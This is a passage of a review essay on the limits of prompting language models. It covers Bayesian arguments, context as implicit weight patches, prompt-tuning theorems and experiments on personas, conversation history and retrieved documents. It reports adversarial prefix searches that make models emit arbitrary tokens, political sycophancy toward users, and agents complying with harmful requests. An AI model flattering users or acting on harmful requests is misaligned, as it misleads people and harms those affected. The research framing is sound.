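Weight training doesn't have this problem, because it changes the rule that turns flips into forecasts. Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks on random coins, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) and an LSTM (an older type that reads its input one step at a time). They then adapted both to the two-coin mixture. Retraining all the weights reached the optimum in both networks, but none of the prompts reached it in either. LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the existing weights,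 also reached it in the transformer.

The proof covers only a single fixed prompt, though, and a prompt policy can avoid this limit when the model generates flips rather than forecasting someone else's. If software chooses at random between a prompt with 20 heads in 100 flips and a prompt with 80, the output over many runs will be close to the two-coin mixture. A company that wants half of its support conversations to be formal and half informal, with nothing in between, can randomly choose one of two system prompts at the start of each conversation.

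A prompt also can't steer a fixed model to a substantially new task. Bayes' rule multiplies a task's prior probability by how well the task fits the evidence, so a task with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the prompt. A coin bias of exactly 0.2137 that never came up in training doesn't count as new, because nearby biases give almost the same forecasts. But strict alternation between heads and tails is new to the coin predictor, which learned only from independent flips, so it still forecasts 0.5 after a prompt of 50 alternations.

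It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks that its training text covered. Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what counts as substantially new at that scale. They also expect real models to fall short of the Bayesian ideal because of limited data, model size and training. Unlike the coin predictor, which can only read flips, a language model can read the sentence "the coin is one of these two". Genewein and colleagues do construct predictors that read a prefix as a program for setting the prior, and a prompt can give such a predictor any mixture. They call the construction artificial and unrelated to how developers currently train large models, but a written instruction still seems closer to such a program than to a list of flips. The two-coin result is therefore better evidence that prompting has limits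 than evidence of where those limits lie for a given chatbot.

The same experiments included soft prompts, the trained vectors that Lester and colleagues put in place of words. For the single 20% coin, six such vectors made both networks optimal, which none of the 64 possible six-flip prompts did. The vectors can achieve more than the same number of flips because they can put a network into internal states that no sequence of real flips produces. For the two-coin mixture, they improved the forecasts but did not make them optimal, even when lengthened to 25 vectors. The Bayesian theory doesn't strictly apply to soft prompts, so this agreement with it is an experimental finding, from networks small enough that the whole study took under six hours on one graphics processor.

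### Context as a temporary weight change

For the coin predictor, prompting and weight training have different limits. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in an exact sense, prompting can have the same effect as weight training.

A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from other tokens into the current one, and a feedforward network then processes the result. Let $A(x)$ be the attention layer's output for token $x$ alone, and $A(C, x)$ its output when the context $C$ comes first. Their difference, $\delta A = A(C, x) - A(x)$, is what the context contributes. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. Then removing the context and changing $W$ by

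$$\Delta_x W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^{T}}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

leaves the block's output for $x$ exactly the same. The superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row, and $\|A(x)\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of the entries of $A(x)$. The change has rank 1, meaning that it is one column multiplied by one row, however large the matrix. Many changes to $W$ would have the same effect, and this is the smallest of them, as measured by the sum of the squared entries.

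The proof takes one line. Applying the new weights to $A(x)$ gives

$$(W + \Delta_x W)A(x) = WA(x) + W\,\delta A\,\frac{A(x)^{T}A(x)}{\|A(x)\|^2} = WA(x) + W\,\delta A = WA(C, x),$$

which is what the original weights give with the context in place. (Most real transformers also add the block's input to its output. This requires a second correction, usually to a bias term, which is a constant that the network adds.)

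An example with two-number vectors shows why this is no lasting update. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are, and suppose that $A(x) = (1, 0)$ without the context and $A(C, x) = (1, 2)$ with it. The formula gives

$$\Delta_x W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the changed weights duly turn $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 2)$. Now give the changed block a different token, one with attention output $(0, 1)$. The patch multiplies this to zero, so the block treats the token as if there had never been a context. The original prompt might have affected that token strongly, but through a different patch. Because $x$ appears on both sides of the fraction, every token needs its own patch, and computing it requires running the model with the prompt first. Dherin and colleagues call the updates implicit because the hardware never carries them out. If the dishwasher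 company deletes "cite the manual" from its prompt, nothing of the rule remains in the weights.

Two generalisations bring the formula closer to working models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every token position and every block, including the layer normalisation that real transformers use to keep their internal values in range. The paper checks the result for one step of generation on a five-layer transformer trained on regression problems. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) covers the Gemma and Llama designs, which lack the bias terms that the earlier proof relied on, and mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the feedforward network is active for each token.

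Goldwaser and colleagues also tested the equivalence on language. They asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and patched the weights instead. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model chose the same token as the prompted model at every step. With less precise 16-bit numbers, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a numerically more stable version of the patch restored full agreement. But the researchers recomputed the patches for each new token to account for both the prompt and the words already generated. They caution that patches computed for one token fail if they are reused while the model generates text freely.

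A single patch can still approximate the effect of a prompt. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact patches for up to 100 sample queries and fitted one fixed matrix, which they call a "thought patch", to all of them. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, the thought patch's error on new queries shrank as the number of samples grew. Goldwaser and colleagues point to parallel work by Mazzawi and others that absorbs more complex prompts in this way. Such an approximate patch would be a real weight edit and would outlast the prompt.

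Dherin and colleagues show that, as tokens arrive one by one, the successive patches have the form of gradient descent, the standard training procedure. This alone doesn't show that a model trains itself on its prompt because, as they point out, any series of weight changes has this form for a suitably chosen loss. Their regression experiments provide better evidence. The implicit patches reduced the error much as ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. The formula itself holds for any prompt, including a useless one, and for any weights, including random ones, so it can't help a developer predict whether "cite the manual" will work.

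### Data that no prompt can fit

Even if every prompt amounts to a weight change, prompts can't do everything that weight training can. A prompt acts on the rest of the network only through attention, whereas an optimiser can set the weights directly.

In a single attention layer, a prefix cannot change how much attention input tokens get relative to each other. The layer gives each input token $j$ a share of attention proportional to $e^{s_j}$, where $s_j$ is a score that depends on the tokens and the fixed weights. A prefix adds terms to the sum that normalizes these shares, so every share shrinks, but the ratio $e^{s_1}/e^{s_2}$ between two input tokens stays the same. If the layer gives "E4" twice as much attention as "dishwasher", it does so under any prefix. The prefix can only add its own contribution to the layer's output and dilute those of the input tokens. Later layers are less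 constrained because the prefix has already altered the internal representations of the input tokens, and therefore the scores between them.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved such restrictions in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. For a single-layer transformer that meets certain technical conditions, they constructed simple datasets that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce. The proofs concern soft prompts, but they also apply to written prompts, because soft prompts can do everything written prompts can. For deeper transformers, they found conditions under which a prompted model can fit only invertible functions, which never give the same output for two different inputs. This would severely limit a support agent, which should often give the same answer to differently worded questions. But the result holds only for models that meet those conditions, and it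 concerns exact memorisation, which few applications need.

Wang and colleagues also compared how many trainable values soft prompts and LoRA need to memorise $n$ examples in a single-layer model. A soft prompt needs at least some multiple of $n$, while some multiple of $n$ is enough for LoRA. The two multiples could be similar, so this doesn't prove that soft prompts need more values than LoRA.

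In the same paper, Wang and colleagues prove that a single transformer can approximate any function from a very large class (those whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes), given a suitable prompt for each function. They divide the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves an enormous but finite number of functions. They number these functions and build a transformer that reads the prompt as a number and computes the matching function. The network can already compute every function on the list, and the prompt only selects one. Both of the paper's results can therefore be true, because a prompt can do almost anything with a transformer built for the purpose but can fail on simple data with a different one. A commercial language model is presumably somewhere in between, and neither theorem determines where.

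### Prompts as control inputs

Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, studies which outcomes a controller can bring about from a given starting point. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models in *Taming AI Bots*. They considered only sentences that a person might have written, and defined a meaning as a class of sentences that count as equivalent. They argued that for any meaning, some prompt can lead a well-trained model to express it, though perhaps with a small probability. They saw this partly as a security concern, since a skilled adversary could exploit it, and proposed that designers build in safeguards to keep the model away from undesirable states.

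Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences and ran experiments on real models. Their central concept is the reachable set. Let $x_0$ be a fixed piece of text, let $u$ be a prompt of at most $k$ tokens placed before it, and let the model always choose the most probable next token. The reachable set is

$$R^k(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k, \text{ the model continues } u + x_0 \text{ with } y\,\}.$$

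This is the test of reach with a limit on prompt length. If some three-token prefix makes a model continue "The capital of France is" with "Rome", then "Rome" is in $R^3$ for that text.

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts that would make a model produce a chosen next token. They used Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, which are now several generations old. An algorithm proposed and improved the prompts, starting with prompts of one token and stopping at ten.

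| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | at least 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | at least 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, likely or not | 46% in Falcon-7b |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where nearly half of all tokens, most of them absurd in context, became the model's first choice after the right prefix of a few tokens. Some of the least likely tokens needed a prefix of no more than four tokens. When the search found a prefix that worked, its length hardly depended on how unlikely the token had been at first. A developer therefore can't safely assume that no prompt will produce a behaviour just because the model rarely shows it.

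These results come from a task very different from steering an agent. The target was one token, and the search could use meaningless strings that no developer would write. Researchers have since measured controllability in dialogue as well. A failed search also does not prove that no prompt can produce the token.

For proof of failure there is a theorem about a single attention layer. Bhargava and colleagues split the layer's output into the part that comes from the fixed text and the part that comes from the prompt. If the first part points too far away from the target, the prompt has to cancel the excess, and $k$ prompt tokens of limited size can cancel only so much. The target is unreachable when

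$$\|Y_{x,\perp}\| > k\gamma,$$

where $Y_{x,\perp}$ is the component of the fixed text's output at right angles to the target and $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed size of a prompt token. The right-hand side grows with $k$, so a longer prompt may succeed where a shorter one can't. The theorem doesn't extend to a whole model with many layers.

### When a little more context tips the balance

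Reachability is all or nothing, but a model can show a behaviour more or less strongly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Bayesian view to predict how that strength changes as the context grows.

The researchers asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say a given statement. Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 similar questions with answers that fitted a certain persona. The five main personas were ones that models normally avoid after training. The researchers also applied activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal values as it runs. They computed the vector by averaging the internal values over each of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other.

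If $p$ is the probability of the answer that fits the persona, their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when both answers are equally likely and negative when the persona's answer is less likely. On the right, $b$ is the prior, the model's leaning before any examples. $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence they provide, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. Steering with strength $m$ shifts the log-odds by $a\,m$, whatever the input. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, turns the log-odds $z$ back into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

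The shape of this function makes sudden changes possible. With the invented values $b = -5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and no steering, the log-odds are $-5 + \sqrt{N}$.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 16 | −1 | 27% |
| 25 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 3 | 95% |

The same increase of 2 in the log-odds adds 4 percentage points at the top of the table and 46 in the middle. If the software always takes the more probable answer, the agent switches even more sharply, rejecting the persona's answer with 24 examples and giving it with 26. The prior matters as much, since steering that raises the log-odds by 1 moves the tipping point from 25 examples to 16. A developer who tested the unsteered agent with 20 examples would have seen mostly normal answers and had little warning that the steered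 agent would favor the persona's answer with the same 20.

Bigelow and colleagues estimated the equation's four values with some steering strengths left out, and the equation predicted the model's behaviour at those strengths well. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas. It was 0.98 and 0.97 for two other models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The equation also predicted the tipping points, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was also 0.98, but that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

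These figures show only how well the curve fills in gaps, because the left-out data came from the same personas and models. Each new persona needs its own fit. A high correlation is also easier to reach when many of the values lie close to 0 or 1, as they do here once there are plenty of examples. For traits that models already show readily, the correlation fell to 0.87. The equation describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, so a single prompt may behave differently. It breaks down under very strong steering, where the answers drift towards chance. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini.

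For calibration, the fitted curve can be used to calculate how many examples a given level requires. With the invented values, that is about 17 examples for 30% and 34 for 70%. But the useful range is narrow, and outside it large changes to the prompt have almost no effect. Something similar may have happened with the knowledge weight of Bo and colleagues, which without a template took effect only at its high setting, although three points would fit many other curves too. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples, not the wording of an instruction, so it remains open whether "cite the manual" and "always cite the manual" lie on such a curve.

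### What training supplied

On all these accounts, a prompt mostly selects and combines what is already in the network. It shifts probability between tasks that training covered, or between a persona and the model's usual one. Even the universal transformer of Wang and colleagues computes only functions that its builders put there. For the support agent, this suggests that a prompt can bring out a habit of citing manuals if the training text contained enough careful technical writing, but is unlikely to work well where the agent needs a skill the model never acquired.

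One experiment fits this picture badly. Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random weights. On the two-coin mixture, its forecasts came close to optimal, but only for about as many flips as the researchers had used to tune the prompt vectors. The same method did very little for an untrained LSTM. Part of the explanation must be that the vectors were trained on the target, so the learning took place in the prompt. Someone who writes a prompt in words has no comparable way to fit it to the network's internals.

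"What training supplied" may also be a very large set. Genewein and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that averages over every computable source of data. A prompt can make this predictor approximate any of these sources, including sources that learn from their input. The prompt may have to be extremely long, and whether short prompts would suffice is an open problem. The more closely a language model resembles this predictor, the less its limits depend on which tasks it was trained on, and the more they depend on how much text it takes to specify a new task.

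None of these results deals directly with independence, but the Bayesian account gives a reason to expect side effects. In that account, a task is a whole source of text, including its tone, opinions and citation habits, so a prompt that makes one source more probable also brings in whatever else went with it in training. This could be why a stronger persona made the debating agents of Bo and colleagues argue more and cite less. People who open with a firm stance may cite fewer reports in the text that the models learned from, though nobody has checked this explanation against the training data.

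## Experiments that change one part of the prompt

If a prompt mostly selects from what a model learned in training, a role description should change the model's opinions and manner more easily than its knowledge. Researchers test this by changing one part of the prompt and keeping the rest the same. Most of these experiments change the role description, which the developer writes. The conversation history and the retrieved documents come partly from other people and from the model itself, so a developer may understand their effects but be unable to control them.

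### Political opinions under an assigned role

Political questionnaires suit such experiments because an assigned ideology predicts most of the answers. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion. The test has 62 propositions, answered on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and produces two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian). Each model took the test with no assigned role, as a centrist, and in roles representing each of the four corners of the compass.

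Wording and format can change such scores, so the researchers used 300 versions of the prompt for every combination of model, role and numerical precision. The versions differed in language, instructions, role wording and answer order. With the usual order, a model that always picked the first option would score +4.36 on the social axis, which would look clearly authoritarian. Averaged over the reversed orders, its score would be in the centre.

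Roles had large effects on the bigger models. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a role, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. Changing the language, by contrast, often moved scores by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. The table shows the share of answers that pointed towards the assigned corner, where 50% is chance.

| Assigned role | Gemma 3 27B: economic | Gemma 3 27B: social | Qwen 3 32B: economic | Qwen 3 32B: social |
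|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% | 79% | 89% |
| Libertarian right | 85% | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 53% | 83% | 46% |
| Authoritarian right | 77% | 81% | 67% | 75% |

Gemma 3 1B stayed at 50% in every role. Its scores are near the centre whatever the prompt, so someone who saw only the scores could mistake it for a moderate.

The authoritarian-left role moved the economic answers as intended but left the social answers near chance. An automatic check found explicit refusals in only 0.04% of the explanations for that role's social answers, so refusals don't explain the result. In one answer, Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. A real authoritarian socialist might well do the same, but the questionnaire counts the answer as libertarian, so part of the failure may come from the test. Debevc and colleagues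 also suggest that authoritarian-left texts may be rare in the training data, or that safety training suppresses these views. The first suggestion would fit the Bayesian account if left-wing economics and liberal social views usually appear together in the training text.

The centrist role also succeeded only in part. It made Gemma 3 27B express its usual opinions more mildly but barely changed which way they leaned. The model chose "strongly" agree or disagree for 61% of economic propositions without a role and for only 21% as a centrist. The share of answers leaning towards the libertarian left went from 71% to 64% on economic questions and from 70% to 71% on social ones.

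Role descriptions had much less effect in *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. The researchers first put an ideology in the system prompt, either as the label "left" or "right" or as a description listing positions on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine mandates. Neither version shifted the answers of most models, including GPT-4.1, by much. The clearest exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. When the researchers instead put the ideology in the user message, as four questions with answers, most models shifted, mainly on economic questions. The shift grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

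The experiment changed both where the ideology appeared and what form it took, so it doesn't show that system prompts are weak. The worked examples might have had the same effect in the system prompt.

When Bianchi and colleagues reworded the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted even more, but in the wrong direction. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models kept to the assigned side. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires. Perhaps the examples also changed how readily a model said yes, although the examples included both kinds of wording to prevent this. A shift in answers is good evidence of a shift in stance only if it persists when the questions are reversed. In a final test that mixed both wordings in six languages, the GPT-5 models still adapted on both axes, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly shifted in English.

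An assigned ideology also competes with the user's to influence what a model writes. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separately varied a description of the user's political group, an opinion in the user's own words, and a persona for the model in the system prompt. The models commented on 450 short news items about American policy, and three model judges scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

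Without a persona, all 13 models leaned towards the user's group even when the user gave no opinion. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted the most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. The models that shifted most towards the user's group tended to shift least towards the user's stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B's scores differed by 10.3 points between users with right-wing and left-wing opinions, compared with 1.1 points for Qwen3-32B, while Kimi-K2.5 moved against the user by 5.2 points.

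Five of the models then received a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. This changed where their comments started on the scale, but having a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user moved them. So a persona can set a stance that partly persists, because the user's influence adds to it instead of replacing it, but it does not prevent flattery. These are all single-turn results, and the judges agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.63 on 100 comments).

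Debevc and colleagues also tested whether political roles affect other tasks by having the role-prompted models label 13,320 texts as hate speech or not. Roles that moved compass scores by several points typically changed the probability of a "hate" label by only 0.02 to 0.14, though that could still change the decision on a borderline post.

### Expert roles and the quality of answers

Developers often tell a model that it is an expert, hoping to get more accurate answers. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests of this, including Basil and others (2025), and describes the effects on accuracy as small, uneven and hard to predict. In one of those tests, Zheng and others (2024) tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit.

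Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematician's persona.

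On MT-Bench, where a model judge scores written answers out of 10, the same personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for mathematics. To explain the difference, Hu and colleagues argue that personas strengthen what the model learned in instruction training, such as tone, format and refusals, but interfere with knowledge from the earlier training on raw text. A "safety monitor" persona, for instance, raised the refusal rate on a set of manipulative requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

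This explanation is plausible, but the MT-Bench results support it only weakly. The benchmark has ten questions per category, and "reasoning" improved by 0.40 while mathematics declined, which doesn't obviously follow from the explanation. Two models further trained on the reasoning of a model called R1 provide better evidence. Their refusal rate was 0% under every persona, apparently because the extra training had erased their safety behaviour. The personas failed the test of reach because the models no longer had a habit of refusing for them to bring out.

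Ji and colleagues studied open-ended tasks instead of exam questions. They took real conversations in which users had assigned a role, made a second version of each without the role, and added the same rules, such as a word limit or a forbidden keyword, to both versions. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns. The table shows how the role changed the scores, in percentage points of each scale, for five of the eight models.

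| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

The last column is the most reliable because a program checked whether answers followed the rules. A model judge scored the other columns against checklists, and it may score an answer as more correct when the answer sounds expert. This could be why correctness rose here while exam accuracy fell in the other study. Ji and colleagues say that roles led models to invent more details, such as studies and statistics. But the average effect is tiny, and two of the eight models improved slightly.

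The loss in rule-following is large and appeared in all eight models. The study measured something different from Hu and colleagues, who found that personas improve format. A judge may like a professionally formatted guideline even if it ignores the user's instruction to avoid commas. For the dishwasher company, a "senior appliance engineer" role might produce more thorough advice but break the reply format that its software expects. This is a clear failure of independence, and a developer who rated only the quality of the advice would miss it.

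### What a role prompt changes inside the model

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, looked for the role in the internal values of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked each model the same question with a role prompt and with its default prompt, recorded the internal values both times, and subtracted:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{role}} - h_{\text{default}}.$$

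Averaging these differences over 90 questions gives a "role vector". Of these questions, 15 came from the role's own field and 75 from other fields, with the two groups weighted equally. The six roles included some close pairs, such as a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law.

The vectors were stable across 30 repeated extractions for each role. Every vector was closest to the average for its own role, even in the close pairs. The questions had limited influence. In Qwen, vectors extracted with questions from a role's own field were compared with vectors extracted with questions from other fields. Their average cosine similarity was 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. With the role prompt, 80% of Qwen's answers were fully in character on questions from the role's own field, compared with 26% on other questions. The role prompt therefore pushes the model in much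 the same direction even on questions that leave little room to show the role.

Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along one direction that all six roles shared, so much of that push was not specific to the occupation. The shared direction could represent something like "playing a role", but its meaning is unknown.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers removed the role prompt and added the vector to the model's internal values, as in the activation steering of Bigelow and colleagues. The share of Qwen's answers that were fully in character rose from 9% to 32%, about the same as with the role prompt. A random vector of the same size had no clear effect. Most of the gain came from the vector's occupation-specific part, which raised the share by 17 percentage points when added alone, compared with 4 points for the shared part.

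Llama's vectors were just as stable but raised the rate by 7 points at best, about 20 points less than the prompt did. So a clear internal trace of a role may not be what produces the behaviour. In both models, prompting changed the behaviour at least as much as steering did. Steering didn't make the role last longer either, because its effect also weakened over 30 turns.

### Earlier turns written by the user

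The conversation history consists of the user's messages and the model's replies, though a developer can cut, summarise or pre-fill it. A user's choice of words can change the model's answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same political questions in the vocabulary of opposing camps, for example using "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed the model's side in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. The average difference in stance was 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

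Building opposing assumptions into the questions had a larger effect, 1.14 points. That figure is harder to interpret, because a model's answers can agree with a premise about pressure on public services without shifting on immigration policy.

Such influence can also outlast the turn in which it enters. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compared conversations in which the user confided more and more before returning to everyday topics with conversations that stayed on everyday topics throughout. After four ordinary turns, 30 effects of the earlier confidences were still detectable, at a median of 58% of their initial size. In one conversation, a user who had mentioned a panic attack later needed to find the instructions for a school project. The model advised them to stop if the search brought on another attack and to ask a trusted adult for help.

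Whether that is a fault depends on the application. A tutoring company might want its agent to remember a panic attack, while a dishwasher company probably wouldn't want a customer's first angry message to affect the tone of every later reply. Because the persistence comes from the user's words, the developer can set it beforehand only with a general rule about what to keep or ignore.

### Earlier turns written by the model

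In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the model's own earlier replies. They kept the user's messages fixed, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The conversations came from 627 tasks, including coding, mathematics and database queries, in which the user revealed the requirements gradually. Models often do worse on such tasks than when they get all the requirements at once.

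Removing the replies had a small average effect on competence, improving performance by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 when the single word "Acknowledged" replaced each reply and 0.068 when "Acknowledged" filled the length of the original reply. The content of the old replies must therefore have done some harm, since the shorter history doesn't explain the gain.

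Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations in which the gradual version had done worse and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure probably overstates how often a single bad reply caused the failure. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, and the researchers had selected poor results, so some would have improved by chance on any new attempt. Most replacements (57.6%) did not change the result. A developer who deletes all earlier replies would therefore discard a lot of harmless text, along with things the user may refer back to.

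Earlier turns can also make an agent safer. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave tool-using agents 400 harmful requests, such as fraud or unauthorised access to data. The harmful request came either first in the session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance, that used the same tools. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent acted safely.

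All seven models acted safely more often after the ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely in 6% of cases at the start of a session, 39% after one task, 55% after five and 58% after twenty. The largest Gemma 4 model tested went from 83% to 92%. All seven were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. A safety instruction in the system prompt raised the rate at every stage, but the models still acted safely less often on early requests than on late ones.

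To find out which part of the history mattered, Sun and colleagues replaced the users' requests, the agent's replies or both. The table shows the percentage of safe outcomes after 20 earlier exchanges for three of the models.

| History before the harmful request | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 53 | 83 |
| Real requests, real replies | 62 | 67 | 92 |
| Real requests, stock agreement ("Sure, I can help.") | 86 | 72 | 90 |
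| Real requests, random replies | 80 | 76 | 94 |
| Real requests, empty replies | 75 | 60 | 89 |
| Random requests, real replies | 26 | 73 | 85 |
| Empty requests, real replies | 49 | 68 | 83 |
| Random requests, random replies | 36 | 77 | 85 |
| Empty requests, empty replies | 57 | 65 | 83 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the requests are the main cause of the improvement in safety. Starting from an empty history, adding only the requests improved safety by 17 points on average across the seven models, and adding only the replies improved it by 8. The results for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 fit this conclusion well, but those for Qwen3.5 do not. Replacing both requests and replies with random text made Qwen3.5 safer than 20 real tasks did, so almost any earlier text seems to help it.

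Surprisingly, Llama 3.3 70B was also safer with stock agreement in the history than with its own replies. This was the most striking result for any model, and it didn't happen because the stock replies taught the model to stop using tools. An agent that never calls a tool can't transfer anyone's money, but Llama 3.3 70B's score on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, fell only from 86% to 84% after such a history. Some other models did lose much of their tool use, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 78% to 50% and Qwen3-30B from 88% to 65%.

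With real replies in the history, scores on two tests of tool use changed by between −4 and +8 points. Safety therefore improved without a general loss of competence, which is encouraging evidence of independence. Sun and colleagues recommend that developers have an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users interact with it, and keep those tasks in the history. This gives developers coarse control over the history, which users will later extend. Most of the gain often comes within the first few tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely in about 40% of cases after twenty tasks.

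It is unclear why ordinary tasks have this effect. The researchers suggest that the tasks activate an "agent persona" that takes more care. As the number of tasks grew, the models' internal values did move towards a region associated with safe outcomes, but that would also happen if, for example, a harmful request stood out more after a series of harmless ones.

### Documents that contradict what the model learned

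Retrieved documents are supposed to change what an agent says about the facts. Suppose the dishwasher company changes the meaning of error E4 and adds a new manual to the search collection, but the model learned the old meaning in training. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies such conflicts in programming, describes a general way to test them. The experimenter first asks the question $q$ alone and records the model's answer, $y_{PK} = M(q)$, then writes a text $c'$ that contradicts this answer. The experimenter asks again with the text in the prompt and records the new answer, $y' = M(c', q)$, which may match the model's memory, the text, or neither.

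Early experiments found that models often relied on their memory over the supplied text. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites this result from Longpre and others (2021), along with later evidence that the outcome depends on how prominent the subject was in the training data and how the text expresses its claim. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) summarises experiments from 2024 in which models relied on memory for well-known facts and followed the supplied text when they were less confident.

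This is roughly what the Bayesian account predicts. Suppose a document multiplies the odds in favour of its claim by 20 (all figures here are invented). If training left the model with odds of 1,000 to 1 that Paris is the capital of France, a document that names London reduces them to 50 to 1, and the model still answers Paris. If the odds for the old meaning of E4 were only 3 to 1, the same factor of 20 makes the new manual's meaning more likely, by about 7 to 1.

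Facts that change over time fit this picture less well. A 2024 study by Marjanovic and others found that models are hard to persuade about such facts, although one would expect them to be unsure because their training text contains several answers. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the changeability of a fact was the strongest and most consistent sign that a model would resist a contradicting text, ahead of the fact's popularity. If this holds generally, it is a problem for retrieval, because developers most need up-to-date documents for facts that change. It also makes confidence and popularity unreliable guides to whether a document will persuade a model.

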